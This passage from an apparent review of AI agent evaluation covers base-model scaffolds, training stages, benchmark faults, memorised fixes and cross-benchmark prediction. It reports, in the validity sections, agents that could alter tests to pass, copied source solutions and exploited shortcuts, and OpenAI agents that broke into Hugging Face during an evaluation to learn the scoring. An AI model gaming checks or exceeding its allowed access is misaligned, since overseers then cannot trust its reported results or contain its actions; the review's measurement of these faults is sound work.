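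A score of zero from an unaided base model is therefore weak evidence about whether it can program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, solved 84% of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in 32 attempts when it took over just before the decisive step. Nobody has published its score with ASAP, so we don't know whether it would do better than MiMo or Qwen on whole tasks.

A model's familiarity with the format may also affect ASAP's own ranking. Qin and colleagues tuned the format on Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo, the two models that then scored highest. Another format might have suited Gemma better. In preliminary experiments, Oh and colleagues found that base models wrote function calls most reliably in JSON, the format that did worst in Qin and colleagues' comparison.

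One way to check is to teach every model the same format. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them again in SWE-agent.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning, with ASAP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 7.1% | 18.7% |

The order stayed the same, although the bottom two models were almost tied both times. Those two gained about 12 points, while the top two gained only about 3. A fairly light course of training removed much of the weaker models' disadvantage, as one would expect if part of that disadvantage came from the format. ASAP probably ranks these models correctly but exaggerates the differences between them.

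### How much help does the prefix give?

The other form of help is the prefix. Qin and colleagues varied its length on the same sample of 100 tasks.

| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 42.0% |

A three-step prefix raised Qwen's score by 9 points and MiMo's by 14. Both models solved about a quarter of the tasks with no prefix, so most of the ability was there without it. The prefix more than doubled MiMo's lead over Qwen, from 4 points to 9. MiMo often explores for too long before editing anything, so it may benefit more from a prefix that already includes some of that exploration.

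The prefix could help both by showing the model the log's format and by starting the investigation. The team describes its purpose mainly as showing the format, but results with a prefix from the same task can't show how much each effect contributes. A prefix from a different task would show the format without revealing anything about the bug. If scores stayed at 33% and 42% with such a prefix, the format would explain the whole gain. This test would be valuable given the criticism of ReAct's examples.

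Which agent wrote the prefix seems to matter much less. The team normally picks each prefix at random from trajectories by three finished models. When a fourth model wrote a new set, no score changed by more than 3 points and MiMo stayed ahead. Some prefixes of more than three steps began to include parts of the solution, which limits how long they can be. Because the prefixes are short, ASAP leaves much more of the task to the base model than the decisive-step tests do, but its scores still reflect a small head start.

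### What changes during training

Because ASAP needs no fine-tuning, developers can use it to follow one model through its training. Qin and colleagues did this with their own 30-billion-parameter model, which they trained in five stages. Stage 1 was general pre-training. Stage 2 used better text, including questions with answers and examples of instructions, but no agent trajectories. The table gives pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified at the end of each later stage.

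| Stage | Context length in training | Agents' trajectories in the data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 tokens | No | 10.15% |
| 3 | 32,000 tokens | Yes | 27.30% |
| 4 | 128,000 tokens | Yes | 29.95% |
| 5 | 256,000 tokens | Yes | 30.65% |

The model learned to use the interface before it could reliably produce usable patches. In stage 2, the share of its turns that the scaffold could read rose from 89% to 99%, and nearly all its tool calls became valid. But only 36% of its runs at that point produced a patch that could be applied to the code.

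The skills needed to finish a repair improved mostly in stage 3. By the end of that stage, the model produced a usable patch in 64% of runs and tested its work in 66%. It also got stuck in loops less often. All three measures improved only slightly in stages 4 and 5.

Stage 3 added the trajectories, but it also quadrupled the context length, the amount of text the model handled at once in training. Some of the jump from 10% to 27% could come from the model being able to read the whole log. An agent's log easily grows beyond 8,000 tokens, and to test the stage-2 model on such logs, the team had to stretch its context with a mathematical adjustment, which may have made the model worse.

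Singhal and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of trajectories and context length by leaving trajectories out of mid-training for one version of their model. Both versions went from handling 8,000 tokens at a time to 256,000, but only the one trained on trajectories improved much on SWE-bench Verified after identical fine-tuning. This suggests that trajectories matter more than context length. However, the fine-tuning also used agentic data, which may have taught all the models to handle long logs, so context length could still matter more for a base model tested directly.

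Qin and colleagues also argue that ASAP detects progress that ordinary tests miss. During the last third of stage 3, the ASAP score rose by 4.35 points, while an average of standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09. In stage 1, the figures were 2.23 and 0.25. The stage-1 result is especially useful because the model had not yet seen any trajectories. By a rough calculation, variation between runs could produce a difference of up to about 1.3 points between two equally good checkpoints, even with eight runs per task. The ASAP gains in stages 1 and 3 exceed that, but the equivalent gain in stage 4 was 1.10 points, which is within that range.

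In stage 2, by contrast, the standard tests rose by 2.31 points and ASAP by 0.73. Stage 2's data resembled the standard tests, while stage 3's resembled ASAP. Scores on each rose most when the training text resembled the test, so developers should be careful about treating either as a neutral measure of progress.

### Before and after post-training

As the third section showed, the post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo recover from failed tests and finish their runs more often than the base versions. They are also better at choosing which files to change. Base Qwen3.5-35B changed exactly the same files as the human solution in 45% of cases, compared with 61% for its post-trained version. For MiMo, the figures were 57% and 72%. With post-training, the overall success rate rose from 34.2% to 49.4% for Qwen and from 37.7% to 74.0% for MiMo.

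The base and post-trained models ran in different scaffolds, but using one scaffold for both wouldn't have made the comparison fair. When Oh and colleagues ran post-trained models in their plain-text format, the average BFCL score fell from 42.8% to 16.3%. It may be fairest to give each model the interface that suits it, as both teams did, and treat the result as a measure of the model and scaffold together.

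The figure for post-trained Qwen also looks low, since Yu and colleagues list 69.2% for the same model on the same benchmark. Only 52% of the model's runs in the ASAP study ended with a submission, so many may have reached a step limit. If so, the comparison understates how much post-training improved Qwen.

The two base models fail in different ways, which a single score would hide. MiMo more often left the code unchanged, but on the sample of 100 tasks, 63% of the patches it produced were correct, compared with 44% of Qwen's. Qwen's failed patches were larger and more often broke something that had worked. Qin and colleagues suggest training Qwen on examples of small, precise repairs, and MiMo on examples of moving from a limited search to an edit. They haven't yet reported whether this works.

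Oh and colleagues asked instead whether post-training reduces the range of tasks that a model can solve at all. Their study started from true base models, unlike earlier studies of this question in agents. The table shows averages for eight base models and their post-trained versions. WebShop is the shopping test used in ReAct, here with a smaller catalogue, and ACEBench consists mostly of short tool-use tasks.

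| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Post-trained, pass@1 | Base, pass@32 | Post-trained, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 15.6% | 42.8% | 49.1% | 61.9% |
| WebShop | 9.7% | 27.2% | 49.2% | 51.8% |
| ACEBench | 42.6% | 76.2% | 87.7% | 87.4% |

With one attempt per task, the post-trained models were far ahead. With 32, the base models had caught up on two of the three benchmarks. With 128, many overtook their post-trained versions, and larger models tended to do so after fewer attempts. In the most striking case, post-training made Gemma-4-31B much more consistent, in its failures as well as its successes. In 128 attempts at each WebShop task, the base version solved 88% of the tasks at least once but no task every time, while the post-trained version solved 26% every time and failed 44% every time.

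Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may be luck. The shop has 1,000 products, and a model that makes 128 varied purchases has many chances to buy the right one. The post-trained models also ran with their optional reasoning mode off. Turning it on for two of them improved their BFCL results, but the base models still caught up.

The evidence is thinner for software repair, which takes more steps and is harder to get right by chance. Base MiMo solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in eight attempts, well below the 74.0% that its post-trained version averaged on a single attempt. Nobody has yet run the comparison with 128 attempts.

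## Are benchmark scores accurate?

Benchmarks sometimes pass agents that didn't do the task and fail agents that did. The comparisons so far assume that neither happens. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues, the team that examined τ-bench, published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such errors. The checklist has two main conditions. A benchmark has task validity if agents can solve its tasks only by using the ability being tested, and if any agent with that ability can solve them. It has outcome validity if the verifier accepts a result exactly when the agent has solved the task.

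τ-bench's airline tasks lack task validity because, as mentioned earlier, an agent can pass many of them by doing nothing. Such an agent scored higher than one built on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, lacks outcome validity because it accepts some programs that don't work.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that they helped correct.

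| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software work) | Agents could change the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passed many tasks | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The verifier accepted signs of an attack that hadn't worked | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | 31 points too high |
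| WebArena (using websites) | The scoring accepted padded or empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The first two figures show what an agent could have scored by using the flaw. They don't measure how far published scores were wrong. A capable agent that made no changes to the airline's database may well have read the rules first.

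Developers have since corrected some of these benchmarks. Besides the fault in the table, Zhu and colleagues closed a second shortcut in CVE-Bench after noticing that agents in trial runs passed that part of the benchmark every time. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%. OSWorld and Terminal-Bench also have repaired versions. Repairs make old and new scores hard to compare, so Singhal and colleagues compare Terminal-Bench scores only within the same version.

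### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is the most important benchmark for the evidence on base models. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

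The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that required one particular solution. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the report didn't describe. In one such task, the report describes one bug, but the tests cover all three bugs that the original code change fixed.

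OpenAI considered these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the most capable model or person. But Claude Mythos 5 fails only about 22 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it must pass at least about 60 of the 82. The model may be good at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or it may have learned the original fixes in training.

OpenAI found signs of the second explanation in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that option and roughly which later version of Django introduced it.

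OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, which was a good way to find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too weak. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect repairs, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI had earlier stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It audited SWE-bench Pro too after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

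A model can score 80.3% on such a benchmark because some broken tasks can still be passed. Some of the tests are so weak that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

### Leaked solutions

OpenAI tested whether models remember SWE-bench's public bug reports and fixes by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one Django task when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models reproduced such material.

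In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified bug report to a model piece by piece, without any code, and checked whether the model supplied details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model they tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%.

The 18% is better evidence of memory than the 65%, which includes cases where a model only named the right file or function and might have worked it out from general knowledge of the project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but up to 53% on code from outside the benchmark.

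Remembering a task doesn't necessarily raise a model's score, since the model might have solved it anyway. To measure the effect of remembering, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting the part around the bug without fixing it.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
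| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The Gemini model's score dropped the most, partly because Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the report lowered them by at most 2.0 points. The agents mainly had more trouble navigating the disguised projects. On one Django bug, an agent needed 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one to reach the same repair.

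The score could also have dropped because the new names fit the code less well (`QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`), which would make a project harder to understand even for a model that had never seen it. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model scored 17.3% both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the new names didn't make the tasks harder, but the model solved only 19 of them. A drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could have masked it.

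An agent that knows Django well is more useful to someone who works on Django, so familiarity with a project isn't always an unfair advantage. A company with private code doesn't get this benefit, so scores on disguised code are probably a better guide for it. Those results also suggest that familiar names and layouts account for a modest part of most scores, although a model could still remember the logic of a fix even when the names have changed.

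Some benchmark tasks include the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual check of SWE-bench results in which 32.67% of successful repairs involved a solution given in the bug report or its comments. An agent can copy such a solution without having seen it in training.

### What this means for tests of base models

Base models can memorise tests too. In an experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), four base models answered questions from 20 standard benchmarks and then kept writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash even reproduced a misspelling of "example" in one programming problem. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the benchmark.

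| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-Preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After this adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because a model gets no credit for a leaked problem even if it could have solved the problem unaided. It can also be too lenient, since a model may have trained on a problem without being able to recite it. Still, such uneven leaks make HumanEval a poor way to compare base models, and may be another reason it predicted later agent scores so badly.

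The experiment didn't include SWE-bench Verified, which the base-model studies use. Yu and colleagues compared their probes with later scores on it, and Qin and colleagues ran base models directly on its tasks.

Remembered fixes can't be the main source of the correlation Yu and colleagues found between probe results and later benchmark scores. Models that remember the fixes could do well on both, but Decisive-Action BPB predicted later scores better with trajectories from DeepSWE, whose solutions were never public, than with trajectories from SWE-bench Verified.

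The later scores could still be wrong. If leaks raised some models' scores more than others', the probes are predicting a partly incorrect ranking. Errors unrelated to the probe results would normally weaken the correlation between those results and the later scores, but the errors could be related if models trained on more public code both write better code and remember more fixes.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has different kinds of task, the DeepSWE probes reached correlations of 0.833 for BPB, 0.796 for Patch MCQ and 0.930 for prefix pass@32. Remembered SWE-bench fixes can't explain correlations this high. Comparing the probe results with the ten models' later scores on fresh tasks would be even more convincing.

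The ASAP scores are more vulnerable to contamination, because the base models had to repair bugs whose fixes are public. MiMo-V2.5 scored highest in SWE-agent and could also recite 73.8% of HumanEval. This shows that its developer failed to keep one famous test out of the training data, but not that the model remembers SWE-bench repairs. In its favour, MiMo also came first on BrowseComp-Plus and a close second on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Running ASAP on disguised projects would show how much of MiMo's software score depends on familiarity with the original code.

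### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also find a shortcut during the run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "protocol validity" for the requirement that an agent can't get a good score without the intended ability. The protocol is everything that affects the score, including the files an agent can read, the websites it can visit and the feedback it receives. A benchmark with good tasks and accurate tests can still fail this requirement if the agent can access the answers.

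Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 recorded runs from July 2026 or earlier. They counted a result as misleading only if a shortcut was available, it affected the result, and the scorer gave credit for it. Opening a hidden file without using it therefore doesn't count, but an empty submission that receives full marks does, even though the agent did nothing to cause this.

A language model made these judgements. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, it found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones. The rates below may therefore be somewhat too low.

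| Benchmark | Runs examined | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (research questions) | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab (research and optimisation) | 36 | 66.7% |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% |
| NL2Repo-Bench (building whole projects) | 104 | 8.7% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite (machine-learning research) | 139 | 0% |

For SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 23 of 106 runs, but the team had picked those 106 because they looked suspicious, so the rate among all runs is probably much lower.

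The 494 Frontier Science runs were the successful ones out of 960. In most of the misleading cases, the agent found the paper a question came from and copied its solution. That isn't necessarily misconduct, and a scientist who needed the answer would be glad to have it. The score is misleading only because the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can work out such answers independently.

Shao and colleagues also estimated how much shortcuts raised scores in five cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increases ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The smallest was for Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. In another case, a program that relied on a regularity in the benchmark's generated data scored 0.639 instead of 0.018, although its code looked ordinary. These cases show how bad the problem can get, but they can't be used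 to estimate the average error.

In August 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It found that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

### Do the remedies work?

Keeping tests out of an agent's reach prevents the worst failures, such as SWE-Lancer's, but hidden tests can still leak into later training. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly repeated their study and found that the newer model did so on 9 of 63 tasks and the older one on 1 of 63.

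The model may have guessed correctly in some of these cases. For example, when asked to harmonise a melody for four voices, it listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but music textbooks also give standard ranges for each voice. It is more telling that when Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

New tasks reduce memorisation for a while. OpenAI found far fewer signs of it on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. DeepSWE's tasks were new in 2026, but they may already be losing this advantage. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so these drops are an upper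 estimate of how much familiarity raised the original scores.

Roig creates fresh tasks with less work by having a program fill in new values and files for every test. This stops a model from memorising answers, but the model could still have been trained on the same type of question. Roig doesn't compare the same models on fixed and changing versions of the tasks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

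Reading trajectories can reveal shortcuts that don't show in the score, as it did with `edit_only`. It works less well when a model uses a remembered solution without mentioning it. Successful repairs can also be compared with the original fixes. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports little similarity between them on its own tasks. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could still have remembered the idea behind a fix. *SWE Atlas* also notes that Anthropic screens three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and excludes the affected problems from its main scores.

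Audits have the clearest record of finding faults. One simple check is to confirm that a known good solution passes. Turkel and colleagues did this for every task in OpenGameEval, and their checks reduced the benchmark from 117 tasks to 113. Every model failed the same six main tasks, so the team also compared those tasks' instructions with their tests, and found no mismatch. These failures are therefore much less likely to be caused by faulty tasks than the failures OpenAI examined.

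One audit isn't enough to find every faulty task. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but at least 82 faulty ones remained. Later reviewers had an advantage because they could start with the tasks that a strong model kept failing.

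## Does success on one set of tasks predict success on another?

Even an accurate score measures success only on the benchmark's tasks, run in one scaffold. People who choose an agent usually want it for other work. How useful the score is to them depends on how different that work is, and on whether they need to know which agent will do best or how often it will succeed.

### From small changes to new domains

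The smallest change is to keep the tasks and replace the scaffold. Qin and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, and the two rankings were closely correlated (ρ of about 0.89). The top two models swapped places and so did the bottom two, but the models in each pair were less than four points apart. Individual scores were less stable than the rankings, changing by up to 11 points between scaffolds.

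Post-trained models' scores can differ even more between set-ups. Post-trained Qwen3.5-35B has a reported score of 69.2% but scored 49.4% in SWE-agent. Using the lower score would move it from sixth to ninth in Yu and colleagues' list of ten models. A ranking can therefore be wrong if it mixes scores from different scaffolds, even if it holds when every model changes scaffold together.

The table shows what happens with larger changes, each starting from SWE-bench Verified. The correlations in the last three rows are calculated from the two teams' published scores.

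| What changes | Models | ρ | Largest change in one model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold (SWE-agent to OpenHands) | 6 base models | 0.89 | 11 points |
| Programming language (SWE-bench Multilingual) | 10 finished models | 0.96 | 35 points |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 10 finished models | 0.83 | 37 points |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 6 base models | 0.94 | 10 points |

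SWE-bench Multilingual has the same kind of task as SWE-bench Verified, but in 41 projects and nine languages. Nine of the ten models scored between 2 and 15 points lower on it than on Verified. The tenth, Gemma-4-26B, fell from 52.0% to 17.3% but dropped only one place, because it was already ninth. A rank correlation therefore hardly reflects the loss of two thirds of Gemma's success rate. Pearson's correlation, which does reflect it, was only 0.82 to 0.85 between Yu and colleagues' coding probes and the Multilingual scores. This is well below the rank correlation, and Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma.

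Two models account for most of the disagreement between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kimi falls from fourth place on SWE-bench Verified to eighth on Terminal-Bench, and Gemma rises from ninth to sixth. The probes rank both models roughly where SWE-bench Verified does, so two of the three probes agree with Terminal-Bench only about as well as SWE-bench Verified does. Yu and colleagues suggest adding trajectories from command-line tasks, which seems sensible, since a test made from software repairs can't be expected to detect skills that software repair doesn't need.

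The six base models' ranking on code repair predicted their ranking on web research surprisingly well. Switching from repairing code to searching documents changed the order no more than changing the scaffold did. But these models range from very weak to fairly strong, which makes a high ρ easier to get.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons themselves differed widely between domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In preliminary results, the horizon for operating a desktop computer was about a hundredth of those for software, contest mathematics and scientific questions, or roughly a minute compared with about an hour and a half for software. Agents have since become much better at using computers, so that gap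 has probably narrowed.

### Is there one general ability?

If agents that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, a single underlying ability might explain all their scores. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation (ρ) of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures.

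The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and reduces all of a model's scores to one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is the standard model of ability from the first section, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score 31% and GPT-5 79%.

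Comparing models doesn't require running every model on every benchmark. If two models were tested on different benchmarks and a third was tested on both, the third model's scores show which benchmark was harder. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a program to search for the values that best reproduced those scores. The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By mid-2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks.

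A single capability estimate for each model summarises its benchmark results fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicts METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between this estimate and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, and the line explained 85% of the variation among the rest. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though METR's tasks are also mostly software. Few models had both results, so this failure may be partly due to chance, but it is a reason to prefer many benchmarks to one.

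The differences between models that a single overall score misses have a lot to do with how well the models work as agents. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its largest weights were all positive. The second gave its largest positive weights to four agent benchmarks, covering office work, two kinds of computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, which is why the title mentions "Claudiness".

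This second component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from similar models before calculating it. But later results fit the same pattern. Epoch AI also calculates separate versions of the index for software and mathematics, and *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general score predicts. Claude's weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared by Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

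Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general component. It may be "deep", meaning that models have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or "contingent", meaning that they have many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce similar benchmark tables. For a task that no developer has trained for, however, a high general score should predict success only if the component is deep. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on, but outsiders can't easily identify one because they don't know what the training data contained.

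### Predicting agents' scores from short questions

If agentic work draws on general abilities, cheap questions might replace some expensive agent runs. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict a model's score on an agent benchmark from its answers to 100 short questions. It started with nearly 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary tests, including MMLU and HumanEval, and 14 finished models with known agent scores.

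The researchers chose some of the 100 questions because success on them tracked the models' ranking on the agent benchmark. For the rest, they also favoured questions that captured the main patterns in the whole pool. They then used a linear formula to convert a model's answers into a predicted score. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the score of the one left out.

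| Agent benchmark | Average error | ρ | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions that need tools) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs reported with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

Predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but rank the models least accurately. This is probably because the 14 models score close together on it, so guessing the average for all of them would also give a small error. On SWT-Bench, the errors are more than twice as large, but the predicted ranking is much better. The ranking columns are more useful for choosing between models, since a small average error may not help with that choice.

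Oddly, of the 100 questions chosen for SWE-bench Verified, 65 involve images, although the benchmark is text only, and just 7 involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of these models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions don't distinguish between them. That is plausible, but with 60,000 candidate questions and 13 models, many questions will match the ranking by chance. Testing on a model left out of the selection prevents these chance matches from counting as success. But 11 of the 14 models have a close relative among the others, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the test is easier than predicting the performance of a new company's first model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models unlike the ones they used, and recommend updating the set regularly.

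PACE also doesn't show that ordinary tests are a good way to choose a base model, because all 14 models it covers were finished ones that could already follow instructions and use tools.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks may also rank models differently because developers prepared their models for some tests and not others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed this difference in preparation. They fine-tuned each of 61 models on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark's other questions, and repeated this for 24 benchmarks.

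They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variation explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%.

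Much of what looked like specialisation seems to have come from differences in preparation. If the same is true of agents, Claude's lead on agentic tasks could reflect what Anthropic trained it for, and another model might match it after the same training.

However, none of the 24 benchmarks is agentic. They cover language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine, mostly in multiple-choice form. The models have at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the largest is 200 times the size of the smallest. When all the models are prepared in the same way, size may determine most of their ranking. For base models, Zhang and colleagues also found that the likelihood of ordinary text before fine-tuning predicted performance afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. This seems to contradict the earlier finding by Zeng, Hui and colleagues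 that likelihood is misleading, but their models were all the same size, so an effect of size would explain the difference.

Extending the method to agents would be difficult, because it needs training tasks for every benchmark and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, many benchmarks no longer provide any. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) may offer a way round this, as it reports similar gains in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks from reinforcement learning without a separate training set. Yu's and Qin's teams did fine-tune several base models identically, but tested them only on software repair, so we don't know whether equal preparation would also make rankings agree between, say, software and customer service.

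### Order and success rate

Predicting which agent will do best is easier than predicting how often it will succeed. Suppose three agents solve 90%, 80% and 70% of one set of tasks. If a new set is harder by 3 units on the scale of Epoch's formula, with a slope of 1, they will solve about 31%, 17% and 10%. The order is the same, so ρ is 1, but a buyer who expected the best agent to solve 90% of the new tasks will see it solve only about 31%.

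Running a few known agents on the new tasks can supply the missing difficulty and slope. Yu and colleagues' scores can be used to check how well this works. For the table, Epoch's formula was fitted to the scores of the best and worst of their ten models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-Nano, on both benchmarks. The fitted formula was then used to predict the other eight models' Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores from their SWE-bench Verified scores alone.

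| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench, predicted | Terminal-Bench, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 75% | 78.7% |
| Hy3 | 78.0% | 73% | 63.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 56% | 34.8% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 70.7% | 54% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 69.2% | 50% | 48.3% |
| Nemotron-Super | 60.5% | 31% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.6% | 26% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 52.0% | 18% | 39.0% |

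Assuming that each model would score the same on both benchmarks gives an average error of 20 points. Using the two reference models to make the predictions reduces the average error to about 8 points. Six of the eight predictions are within 10 points, but Kimi's is 21 points too high and Gemma's is 21 points too low. No choice of difficulty and slope can fix both, because the formula always gives the more capable model the higher score, and the order of these two models reverses between the benchmarks.

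The only reliable way to find the success rate of an agent like Kimi on new tasks is to run it on some of them. Running it once on each of fifty tasks would measure a success rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. That margin is wide, but it would have been enough to show that Kimi's 71.3% success rate on software repair didn't carry over to the command line.

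## How do agents do on open-ended tasks?

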